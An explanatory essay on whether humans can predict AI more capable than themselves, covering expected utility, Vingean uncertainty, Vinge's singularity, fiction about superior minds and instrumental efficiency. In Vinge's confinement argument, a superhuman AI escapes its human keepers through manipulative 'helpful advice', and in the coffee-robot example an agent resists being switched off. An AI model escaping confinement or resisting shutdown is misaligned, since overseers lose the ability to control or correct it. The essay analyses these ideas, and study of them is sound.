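# Can humans predict an AI more capable than themselves? Goals, intentions, actions and outcomes

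## What it means to predict a more capable agent

Predicting a more capable agent means forecasting what a person, an organisation or a machine will do when it is better at the task than the forecaster. For example, a chess player facing a much stronger opponent knows that he will try to win, and she can be fairly sure he will succeed. But she doesn't know which moves he will make, because if she could find moves that good, she would play them herself. An old claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that everyone will face a similar problem once machines are more capable than people, and will be unable to work out what the machines are trying to do or how they will do it.

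Chess fits only half of that claim. The weaker player knows that her opponent is trying to win, but she can't predict how he will do it. Anyone judging the claim therefore has to distinguish four things that one might predict about an agent: its goal, its intentions, its actions and the outcome. People often blur these terms in ordinary speech, and this has confused the debate about superhuman machines.

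### How an agent chooses

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to bring about. An action is a single step, such as one chess move or one turn at a junction. The outcome is the state of the world that the agent's actions lead to, such as a won game. A goal is what the agent ultimately pursues. Theorists often write a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers represent only preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that utility need not track money, pleasure or self-interest, so someone who would rather give to charity than dine well also has a utility function.

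Agents rarely know for certain what an action will lead to. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, handles this with a weighted average:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The expected utility of an action *A* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes *o*, each multiplied by the probability of *o* supposing the agent does *A*. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

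The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank the outcomes in the same order but leave the umbrella at home, because the expected utility of leaving it would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. An observer who knew the forecast and the walker's order of preference could therefore still get the choice wrong. To predict an action from a goal, an observer also has to know how much the agent prefers one outcome to another.

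Predicting an agent also requires knowing what it believes. With the first set of utilities, if the walker puts the chance of rain at 0.4 instead of 0.6, leaving the umbrella is worth 6 and the choice flips again, even though the goal hasn't changed. The choice depends on the walker's own estimate of the chance of rain, however inaccurate. That estimate comes from the walker's world model, an agent's internal picture of what causes what, which it uses to judge its options.

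Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, put the world model at the centre of a formal account of AI systems. For a single action, and with the utility written *U*, their assumption about how such a system chooses comes to this:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{M}}\left[\,U \mid do(a)\,\right]$$

The agent takes the available action *a* with the highest expected utility according to its own world model *M̂*, and this expectation may differ from what would really happen. The term *do(a)* means that the agent performs the action rather than merely observing it. A belief, on this account, is any probability statement that follows from the model, such as that a certain decision has an 80 per cent chance of producing a certain event. The model is a mathematical description of the system's behaviour and is not meant to describe what goes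 on inside the machine.

Their medical example shows how much a prediction can depend on *M̂*. An AI system chooses treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects, and it has correctly learned the effects of every treatment. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two world models fit everything observed so far, but a different treatment is best under each, so an observer who knows the system's objective exactly still cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

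All of this is an idealisation. The encyclopedia notes that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real situations, and an AI system may not maximise anything as neatly as the formula assumes. The formula is still useful here because it separates three ways a prediction can fail: the observer may have the wrong utilities, have the wrong world model, or, like the weaker chess player, have both right but be unable to calculate the best action.

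### What counts as a successful prediction

Expected utility theorists commonly read a probability as a degree of belief, so giving rain a probability of 0.6 means being 60 per cent confident that it will rain. An observer's forecasts about an agent can be read the same way. These probabilities are separate from the agent's own probabilities about the world, so the observer can be very unsure what the agent will do even when the agent is quite sure what to do.

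Forecasts of this sort are calibrated when events given a probability of *x* per cent happen *x* per cent of the time. Calibration is valuable, but it can be easy to achieve. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page of an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each of them a probability of 5 per cent. Exactly one of the moves will happen, so one in 20 of her forecasts comes true and she is perfectly calibrated. She needs to know only the rules of chess to do this.

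A second observer who gives 90 per cent to a single move each turn, and is right nine times in ten, is no better calibrated than the first, but she knows far more. The two differ in how far they can concentrate their probability on a few possibilities without losing calibration. Predictability is therefore a matter of degree, ranging from a flat guess over all legal moves to naming the exact move every time. Showing that exact prediction is impossible rules out only the upper end of this range.

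### More capable, and at what

An agent is more capable than its predictor in a stated domain when it reliably finds better actions there than the predictor can. This is close to the best-known general definition of intelligence, from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gives it as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition considers only performance, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007) rejects adding limits on time or computing power to it as either superfluous or wrong. By this standard, a chess program that wins by examining far more positions than a human could is the better player.

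The words "in a stated domain" matter because one agent can be more capable than another in some domains and not in others. A taxi driver may be more capable than his passenger on the streets of one city and nowhere else. In some domains, no agent can surpass a skilled human. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which a player can explore completely. A human who has done so already plays as well as anything could, so no machine will baffle her unless it tries to influence her directly instead of just playing the game.

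The extreme case is a superintelligence, an agent more capable than any human in practically every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual sense in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he described an intellect that would far surpass even the ablest people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. He left open whether it would run on a computer and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things that no single person could, they perform much worse than one human brain in many fields, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* similarly argues that companies outperform individuals on mental work that divides well among many paid people, but on other tasks reach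 at most the level of a very able human.

No superintelligence exists, but some machines already surpass their makers in a single domain, so part of the question concerns the present. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, though neither program's developers could have done so themselves. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequence far better than its designers could by their own judgement. A general-purpose AI system can be ahead of its builders at one task and behind them at the next, so there is no single answer to whether it is more capable than us or whether people can predict it.

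### Four targets, three cases

The table compares the four targets of prediction across three agents that most people have dealt with: a chess player much stronger than the forecaster, a taxi driver taking a stranger to the airport, and a large company with serious competitors.

| | Goal | Intentions | Actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess player** | Easy: to win | Hard: the plan behind a move may show only later | Hard, except where the position forces a reply | Easy: the stronger player wins |
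| **Taxi driver** | Easy: the passenger named it | Partly easy: reach the airport in time, by some route | Hard: left, right or straight on at each junction | Easy: arrival at the airport |
| **Company** | Easy in outline (profit, survival), harder in detail | Mixed: it announces some plans and hides others | Mixed: much is routine, the large decisions are not | Mixed: it will probably exist next year, but its new product may fail |

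In the first two rows, the actions are hard to predict but the outcome is easy to predict. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. For example, as a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes more certain of the result and less certain of the program's next move.

Prediction in those rows is easy only under certain conditions. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists them for the airport case, with a friend driving instead of a taxi driver. The passenger has to know that the driver wants her to catch her flight, that he can plan well enough to get her there, and that he knows the city. She doesn't need to know the city herself, or even where in it the journey starts. If she lacks any of those three pieces of knowledge about the driver, she can no longer be confident of arriving.

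An outcome is easy to predict from an agent's goal only when the agent outmatches whatever stands in its way. The conditions are weaker in the company row, because the company's rivals are about as capable as it is and want the same customers. Knowing what the company wants therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether it will get it. The same is true of a game between two equally strong grandmasters.

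The goal column looks easy because the goals were given in advance, which has nothing to do with anyone's intelligence. The rules of chess define winning, and the passenger told the driver where to go. When nobody has fixed or announced an agent's goal, an observer loses this help, and the outcome also becomes much harder to predict.

### Intentions as goals and as plans

People usually raise the old claim by asking whether humans can imagine what a superhuman machine would intend. This could mean imagining either the machine's ultimate goal or its plan for reaching it.

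The word "intention" can cause confusion because it has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three: intending to do something in the future, doing one thing with the intention of achieving another, and doing something intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about what unites them. In one influential answer, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action, which people settle in advance and then fill in. A sense based on Bratman's account suits the problem of prediction, where an agent's intention is the goal it is currently pursuing, together with the subgoals and plan it has adopted.

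*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), which proposes a formal vocabulary for describing agents, uses a student to illustrate the difference between a goal and a plan. Her goal is a degree in computer science. Her plan is an ordered series of tasks: enrol, attend courses, register for examinations while registration is open, and graduate. If she fails an examination, she adds new tasks and rearranges the rest, but her goal stays the same. Her parents may know her goal for all four years without knowing what she intends to do on any given day.

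*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for intention that can apply to machines, though it acknowledges that no theory of intention for AI agents is generally accepted. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he had been sure of getting the money anyway. He foresaw that the car would be destroyed but did not intend it, because he would still have set the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

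The test also identifies intentions to achieve intermediate steps toward a goal. Ward and his co-authors describe a robot that has to fetch coffee. It acquires beans, operates the espresso machine, and resists attempts to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If any of these results were guaranteed anyway, the robot could skip that step, so by the test it intends all of them. But people can apply the test only to outcomes they have thought of. An owner who knows the robot's complete goal is to fetch coffee might list the beans and the espresso machine among its intentions without realizing that it also intends to stay switched on.

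## The science-fiction idea that imagination fails at the singularity

Science-fiction writers ran into this problem when they wrote about superhuman minds, because they had to invent those minds' words, plans and reasons using only their own. The idea that human foresight fails once machines surpass people comes mainly from the trouble one writer, Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), had with this. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and won several Hugo awards for his fiction. He called the point where foresight fails the singularity.

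### The story that nobody could write

In 1962, during his last year of high school, Vinge wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he told the plot to his younger sister, who thought it sounded dull except for the chimpanzee that would try out the link before the man did. He decided she had a point, and planned to write a story about the chimpanzee first, then the important one about the man once the first had made him famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", and published it in March 1966.

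The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, has access to the computer that stores the US government's files, including secret ones, and is on the run from the underground complex where he lives. Vinge conveys Norman's new powers by interrupting his thoughts with reference text. When Norman passes a transport vehicle, its maintenance manual fills his mind, including the penalties for unauthorised reading. He later needs a password urgently, but first gets a technical report on the mathematics of passwords. He also steals a light aircraft and stalls it, even though he has correctly recalled its stall speed.

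Olson's *Singularity*, a survey of Vinge's fiction, describes Norman, a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence who really only wants to read. Norman has a better memory than any reader but no better judgement, so a human author can imagine how he would think and act. He is afraid of being caught, likes adventure stories, and packs his favourite books before he flees.

The human hero would have started at the reader's level of intelligence and risen from there, but Vinge never wrote his story. In a comment in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, which Arbital transcribes, Vinge explains that he once tried something similar, and that Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell was rejecting that related story, and he never received the planned sequel. He was also judging a manuscript as an editor, so his reply concerns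 what would work in fiction, and the line Vinge quotes gives no reason for his judgment.

Vinge drew a broader lesson from the experience. He wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He said that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Arbital's transcription of the comment describes a problem that "writers face", while Leggiere (1998), in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, has "we face". The second wording extends the problem to everyone, but the difficulty authors have with characters need not apply to everyone's forecasts.

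### What Vinge claimed

Vinge's first published piece on the singularity was a short opinion column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalls using the word a year earlier on a panel at an AI conference, where he said that human-level AI would shake the world, but that whatever followed superhuman AI would be "fundamentally unintelligible". In his favourite illustration, a time machine brings Mark Twain to the present. Twain might be surprised, but he would understand it within a day or two, whereas nobody could explain the present to a goldfish. Past inventions had consequences that people failed to foresee but could understand afterwards. In Vinge's view, people would be unable to understand the consequences of superhuman minds even afterwards.

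Vinge (1993) stated the idea in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and gave two reasons. Minds smarter than ours would speed up progress, including the making of still smarter minds, so change would keep accelerating. Those minds would also differ from ours as much as ours differ from animals' minds, so human experience would be a poor guide to them.

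The essay's best-known image, the "opaque wall across the future", describes a difficulty that writers of "hard" science fiction already faced. These writers try to work out in detail what technology may do, and they had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years ahead. Vinge wrote that their most careful extrapolations now led to it in the near future. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to posthuman times, and by 1993 even interplanetary ones did. He expected people in other creative fields to feel the same difficulty.

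Forecasters had been wrong about technology before. In *Terrible Angels*, a history of the singularity in science fiction, Broderick (2012) counts among the idea's forerunners G. Harry Stine, who complained in 1961 that science fiction was too conservative. Broderick calls Stine's projections wildly optimistic and erroneous. A better forecaster might have avoided Stine's mistake, whereas Vinge claims that past a certain point no human forecaster can make a good projection.

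Vinge's own essay describes some of what might follow the singularity. He predicts that an ultraintelligent machine would not remain a human tool, expects that the new world would still have uses for automation at about the human level, and names human extinction as one possible result. The essay therefore doesn't support his most sweeping claim, made in a 1995 *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), that the name "singularity" fits because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

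Vinge also predicts that a superhuman machine would escape confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly and let little data in or out. He argues that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free. Vinge predicts an intention (to get out) and an outcome (getting out), but he doesn't say what the advice would be.

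The prisoner in that example is only fast, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". He distinguishes this from a "strong" kind that would be more than a human mind at high speed. He suggests that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight. Yet Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, makes predictions about the strong kind too. He expects that strongly superhuman minds would exchange information much faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He even says that thinking about such minds yields our best guesses about the world after the singularity, which implies that some guesses are better than others.

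Vinge's comparison of the singularity with a black hole also allows for some prediction. In the Lightspeed interview, he says that only a few types of information can be obtained from a black hole, and that he had meant the singularity to be a social or technological example of the same thing. Astronomers can measure a black hole's mass without knowing what fell into it. If the comparison is a good one, humans could predict some coarse facts about a world run by superhuman minds, but not the details.

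Vinge also conceded that the future would be unintelligible only to people who had not amplified their own minds. A friend in robotics had told him that anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence" would understand it, and that he planned to do so himself.

His position is more moderate than his slogans. He expects models based on human-driven history to fail once something smarter than humans is in charge, and detailed extrapolation to fail with them, but he thinks a few broad guesses by analogy may survive. The singularity is still an odd thing to forecast, because the forecaster is confident about the event but admits to knowing almost nothing about what follows. *Historicism, Science fiction, and the Singularity* places such speculation between two kinds of forecast that the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished, "technological prediction" and the "prophecy" that he scorned. A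 group of scholars debated the essay's forecasts in 1998.

### The narrower version

A narrower version of the idea defines the singularity as the moment when humans can no longer model what machines intend. This version has no known author and is best treated as a reading of Vinge. Common summaries of his idea are as broad as his own definition. A review of his novel *Rainbows End* in the magazine Strange Horizons describes a moment beyond which the future becomes incomprehensible. The introduction to a reprint of the essay, *What is the Singularity?*, on a website of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's writings, says that no current model of reality is good enough to predict beyond the event. Neither summary mentions intentions, and Vinge's definition in the essay doesn't either.

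For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and the failure of human models is a result of it. The narrower version defines the singularity as that failure. If somebody built a superintelligence and its makers could still tell what it was trying to do, the singularity would have arrived only by Vinge's definition.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The planned story that led him to the idea was about a man, so a definition that mentions only machine intentions leaves out his original case.

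Neither kind of ignorance implies the other. A government might know that a superhuman research system is trying to make cheaper batteries and still have no idea what the economy will look like after ten years of its inventions. Conversely, a chess program's plans might baffle everyone while its effect on the world stays small and easy to foresee. The broad claim is about the course of history, which depends on many agents and on physics as well as on any one mind, whereas the narrow claim is about a single mind.

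Vinge's goldfish lends the narrower reading some support. A goldfish that understands nothing about its owner's world presumably doesn't understand the owner's intentions either, so "completely unknowable", taken literally, includes the narrower claim. But Vinge did predict what his superhuman prisoner would try to do, and his argument against confinement depends on that prediction being right.

### How novelists get round the problem

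Writers continued to write about superior minds despite Campbell's verdict. Vinge thought the best a writer could do was "creep up on the Singularity and hang ten on its edge", a surfing term for standing with all ten toes over the front of the board. His novella *True Names* (1981) does this. A computer network enormously enlarges the mind of its hero, a hacker known as Mr. Slippery, and Vinge writes that the human he had been was "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". The image conveys how large the mind is without making the reader follow any of its larger thoughts.

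In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a hacker named Case works for an AI called Wintermute and discusses its motives with the Dixie Flatline, a computer recording of a dead hacker's mind. The Flatline tells him that nobody can work out an AI's motives, because it isn't human. He admits that he isn't human either, but says he at least responds like one. Yet the plot depends on Wintermute having a goal that Case eventually learns, which is to join with a second AI. Wintermute succeeds, and when Case asks the combined mind whether it now runs the world, it replies only that things are things. Gibson tells the reader what Wintermute wanted and that it succeeded, but not what it is like to be the combined mind.

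In *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, a supercomputer that the American military built as a strategist loses interest in strategy and lectures to human scholars instead, first about humanity and then about itself. In the lecture about itself, Golem describes intelligence as a series of levels separated by zones of silence, so that a mind climbing to the next level loses contact with those below. Golem later stops speaking, and the afterword, written by a human character, can only guess why. Lem could write the lectures because they express his own philosophy at a level Golem's human listeners can follow, and the book ends at the point where Golem would have to think something Lem couldn't.

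No superior mind appears in Ted Chiang's story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", which the journal *Nature* published in 2000. The story takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal, and opens by remarking that nobody has submitted original research to the editors for 25 years. "Metahumans", people with enhanced minds, now do all the new science. Human scientists interpret the metahumans' publications or take apart their inventions to find out how they work. The editorial says almost nothing about how metahumans think, but a good deal about how their existence has affected everyone else, which is a believable forecast of an outcome.

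Vinge's own solution was to keep the superior minds far away. In Lightspeed, he explains that he invented the "zones of thought" to get round the limits that the singularity puts on science-fiction writers, and admits that the assumption behind them is magical. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature vary with distance from the centre of the galaxy. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, no intelligence can exist at the core, Earth lies in a slow zone that allows only limited AI, and godlike minds live in an "unknowable" region at the outer edge. In the prologue, human researchers at that edge wake an ancient and hostile power. The narrator wonders how to describe it and admits that even an all-knowing storyteller would be daunted. The rest of the story follows people and aliens whom readers can understand. These characters can't understand the power, but they know it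 will keep swallowing civilisations by the million unless somebody stops it, and they plan accordingly.

Vinge had taken a blunter approach in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), which skips the singularity altogether. Its characters jump into the far future inside fields that stop time and find that the rest of humanity has gone. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) goes further into the singularity than most fiction, following events for several decades. But according to Vinge, by the time the story reaches the 2070s, Stross was no longer seriously claiming that the world would look as he described it.

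These books show very little of the superior mind's reasoning from the inside, and few of the individual steps it takes to achieve its goal. They often do describe the goal itself and the consequences of the mind's actions.

### From characters to forecasts

The difficulty of portraying a superhuman mind in fiction doesn't show that forecasters can't predict one, because novelists and forecasters need different things. A novelist must decide what a character says and does at each moment. If a superhuman character is supposed to make a brilliant plan, the author has to come up with the plan or hide it. Campbell was right about that, and a weaker chess player has the same trouble predicting her opponent's next move.

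A forecaster often doesn't need to know the plan. Anyone can write "The grandmaster beat him in thirty moves" without being able to play any of those moves. A novel needs more than that, because readers want to see how things happen and what they felt like. So when an author fails to write a convincing superhuman character, that is good evidence that humans have trouble inventing its moves and imagining its inner life, but much weaker evidence that they can't forecast its goal or its success.

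Even as evidence about thinking, the failure of imagination applies only to what Vinge calls strong superhumanity, where a mind has thoughts the author could never reach in any amount of time. An author can write a mind that is merely fast, Vinge's weak superhumanity, by taking longer to work out its thoughts. Detective novelists do this when they spend months arranging a case that the detective solves in a minute, though they also have the advantage of choosing the murderer.

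The novels also don't show that goals are easy to predict. Readers learn Wintermute's goal because Gibson chose it, and he had to choose one that a human could understand. A real machine's goal may not be understandable to humans. A goldfish might fail to predict its owner because it has no concept of going on holiday, and humans could be missing similar concepts, a possibility that philosophers have debated. Fiction can't settle that debate, because authors can't write about a concept they don't have.

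In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a polemic against speculation about AI, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) allows that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments. But he denies that it yields valid foresight, because it is drama made for popular consumption. Many of his complaints about the genre are matters of taste, though he is right on this point. If a vivid fictional AI is poor evidence of what real machines will do, then an author's inability to write one is also poor evidence about whether people can predict real machines.

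## Predicting the outcome without predicting the moves

A forecaster can expect a grandmaster to win without being able to name any of his moves, but it is less obvious what she is relying on. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a game between Kasparov and Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so he can only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he can find himself. He therefore makes the same guess for both men in any given position. Yet he believes that Kasparov is the better player, and it isn't clear what that belief predicts.

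His answer is that it predicts the game will end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. There are so many such positions that the prediction gives almost no information about where the pieces will stand, but many other positions would prove it wrong. The stronger his belief, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win. Someone who gives Kasparov a 75 per cent chance thinks more highly of him than someone who gives him 50 per cent, even if the two agree about every move.

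The passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport makes the same sort of forecast. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable because people usually predict a process by picturing its present state and working forward. Sometimes they can skip the intermediate steps. If a coin starts heads up and is turned over once a minute, anyone can work out that it will show heads after 100 minutes without imagining each turn. But they could use the same shortcut for any minute in between, whereas the passenger can predict where the journey will end without being able to predict which way her friend will turn at each junction.

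We can predict the arrival without predicting the route because the friend chooses each turn to reach the airport. If a street is closed, he takes another, so the closure can make a forecast of his route wrong without changing where he ends up. Richard Kennaway, a reader of Yudkowsky's sequel, *Aiming at the Target*, suggests an experiment in which someone gets a list of turns but isn't told the destination. A single road closure would be enough to keep them from reaching it.

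Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, even though they had built it. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) explains why this was unavoidable. There are far too many chess positions to store a move for each one. Even if the programmers had managed it, they would have chosen every move themselves, and the program would have played no better than they did. So they gave up the ability to predict how Deep Blue would answer a particular attack on its king, but kept a justified confidence that its moves would tend to steer the game into positions that the rules count as wins.

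Knowing Deep Blue's goal did not let its programmers predict whether it was strong enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won the 1996 match 4–2, as a correction on Arbital's *Deep Blue* points out, and *Chess and Informatics* gives the score of the 1997 rematch as 3.5–2.5 to Deep Blue. The programmers knew its goal equally well both times.

### A random player with the same forecast

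Arbital uses a thought experiment to argue that an observer's forecast of a game's result isn't contained in her forecasts of the moves. The observer plays chess against Deep Blue and writes down, for every position, the probability of each move it might make. A second program, RandomBlue, then draws its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn, her forecast is the same for both programs, yet she expects Deep Blue to beat her and doesn't expect RandomBlue to.

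A simplified game puts numbers on the difference. Suppose that every position offers 20 legal moves and that two of them lose at once. The observer knows that there are two but can't tell which. The strong player can tell, and never plays either. For the observer, any given move has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is one of 18 moves that the strong player seems equally likely to choose:

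$$P(\text{move}) = 0.9 \times \frac{1}{18} = 0.05$$

She therefore gives each move 5 per cent, and her forecasts are calibrated. Now a random player draws its moves from that forecast. On each turn it has a 2 in 20 chance of picking a losing move, so its chance of surviving 30 turns is

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.042$$

The random player survives all 30 turns about 4 per cent of the time, and more than half the time it has lost by the seventh. The strong player always survives all 30. The observer's move forecasts would score equally well for both players, yet she should bet heavily that the strong player will survive and that the random player won't.

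The observer doesn't know which two moves lose, and only the strong player's choice depends on that. Her probabilities for each move leave out this dependence, so they aren't enough to predict the outcome. She also needs to believe that the player picks moves because they are good.

Arbital traces this to her limited ability to calculate. If she could follow every line of play to its end, she would know which two moves lose and would give them a probability of zero. A player choosing moves at random from that forecast would then avoid them too. People can already do this for chess positions with no more than seven pieces. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) describes public databases that list the result of perfect play from each such position and the moves that lead to it. An observer with one of these databases can recognise a blunder as reliably as any machine.

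The same is true of the airport journey. A passenger who knows nothing about the city might assign a one-third probability to each of left, right and straight on at every junction. A driver who chose by rolling a die would match those probabilities exactly, but the passenger would almost certainly miss her flight.

### Good and bad surprises

In the simplified game, the observer considers every legal move equally likely, so no move can surprise her much. In real chess, she considers some moves far less likely than others, and what she should conclude from an unlikely move depends on who played it.

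Suppose the strong player can give up his queen. The observer sees no reason to do so, but she allows a 2 per cent chance that the sacrifice wins in a way she has missed. If he makes the sacrifice only when it wins, she should give the move a probability of 2 per cent. When he plays it, she can conclude that it wins. The random player draws its moves from the same forecast, so it also gives up its queen 2 per cent of the time, whether or not the sacrifice works. When it makes the move, she learns nothing about the position, and there is still a 98 per cent chance that it has lost its queen for nothing.

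A strong player makes a move only if he rates it above every alternative. If the observer thought the move unlikely, she must have thought another move was probably better. When he plays it, she should raise her opinion of it and perhaps lower her opinion of the move she expected.

Unpredictability isn't in itself a sign of skill. Another reader of *Aiming at the Target* thought Kasparov would have more trouble predicting a weak player's moves than the weak player would have predicting Kasparov's. Both players know that Kasparov will win, most likely because the weak player will eventually leave a piece undefended, but Kasparov can't tell when that will happen. The weak player's surprising moves usually help Kasparov, much as the random player's surprising moves help the observer.

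### Instrumental efficiency

In the queen example, the observer trusts the strong player not to miss anything that she can see. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* turns this trust into a definition. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much of what the agent wants as the best strategy the observer can think of. If *K* is the set of options she can think of, and *a\** is the agent's choice, then

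$$EU(a^*) \;\ge\; \max_{y \in K} EU(y)$$

where the utilities are the agent's own. The formula doesn't identify *a\**, but it does set a minimum for how good the choice must be. If the passenger knows a route that should take 40 minutes, an efficient driver in a hurry will choose one that should take 40 minutes or less, whichever way he goes.

Efficiency also lets an observer reject some predictions. Suppose someone claims that an agent will do X, but the observer knows of an option Y that would serve the agent's goal better. She can conclude that the agent won't do X, unless Y has a flaw she has missed or X is better than it looks. She still can't conclude that it will do Y, because there may be an even better option she hasn't thought of.

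Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* applies this to an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To predict whether it would trade with humans or turn them into paperclips, people should ask which would produce more paperclips. If they can see that trade would produce fewer, they should expect the machine to see that too. People who picture the machine as a sort of person may instead imagine persuading it to trade on the grounds that humans are productive.

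The same page compares a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. A fairly strong amateur might beat the older engine, and might also notice that it moves its queen more often than it needs to, which would help her predict its moves. She can't detect any such habit in the newer engine, and can explain a move only by saying that it probably leads to a win. As the engine improves, she has fewer quirks to base predictions on and has to rely more on its goal.

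According to Arbital, no agent is efficient relative to everybody except in very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. Companies certainly aren't. A company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or reverses some other mistake that investors had recognised for years, so outsiders knew of a better option long before the company took it.

Even the best chess engines misjudge some positions that humans can assess correctly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* discusses fortresses, positions in which one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. In the essay's example, a human can easily see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, a leading engine, evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search gets close to the point where the game would be drawn under the rules. Yet Stockfish is rated about 3700,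 more than 800 points above the human record, and beats every human player.

An observer can therefore predict the outcome without assuming that the agent is fully efficient, as long as its mistakes are too rare or too small to change the result. Commenters on the Arbital page argue that debates about superintelligence rarely require assuming full efficiency, and one person concedes in a reply that people often assume more than their conclusions require.

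### Thermostats and pinballs

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that people can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps when no intelligence is involved. One of them gave the example of a pinball machine. The ball's path through the bumpers is hard to calculate, but everybody knows that gravity will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

RandomBlue helps distinguish this case from chess. If someone replaced each bounce with a random draw from the observer's forecast for that bounce, the ball would still reach the hole, because the forecasts already include its tendency to move down. Another reader noted in the discussion that the odds for each bounce are enough to predict the outcome, whereas an observer who has the odds for each of Kasparov's moves also has to know that he is trying to win.

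Gravity's effects are also easy to block. If something covers the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. Water won't flow a short way uphill to reach a much longer descent, but a driver will head away from the airport for a mile to reach a faster road.

A different reader suggested that nature does have an aim, namely disorder, which is why gas expands to fill a vacuum. But almost every possible arrangement of the gas counts as spread out, so nobody needs to credit it with an aim in order to predict that it will spread. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* offers a measure that captures the difference. Take all the possible outcomes, and let *f* be the fraction of them that are at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one that happened. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is then

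$$\log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

An agent that hits a target containing one outcome in a million has exerted about 20 bits of optimization. If the target contains 99.9999 per cent of all outcomes, the agent has exerted about a millionth of a bit. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can measure this exactly outside small, formal domains, but the comparison doesn't depend on exact figures.

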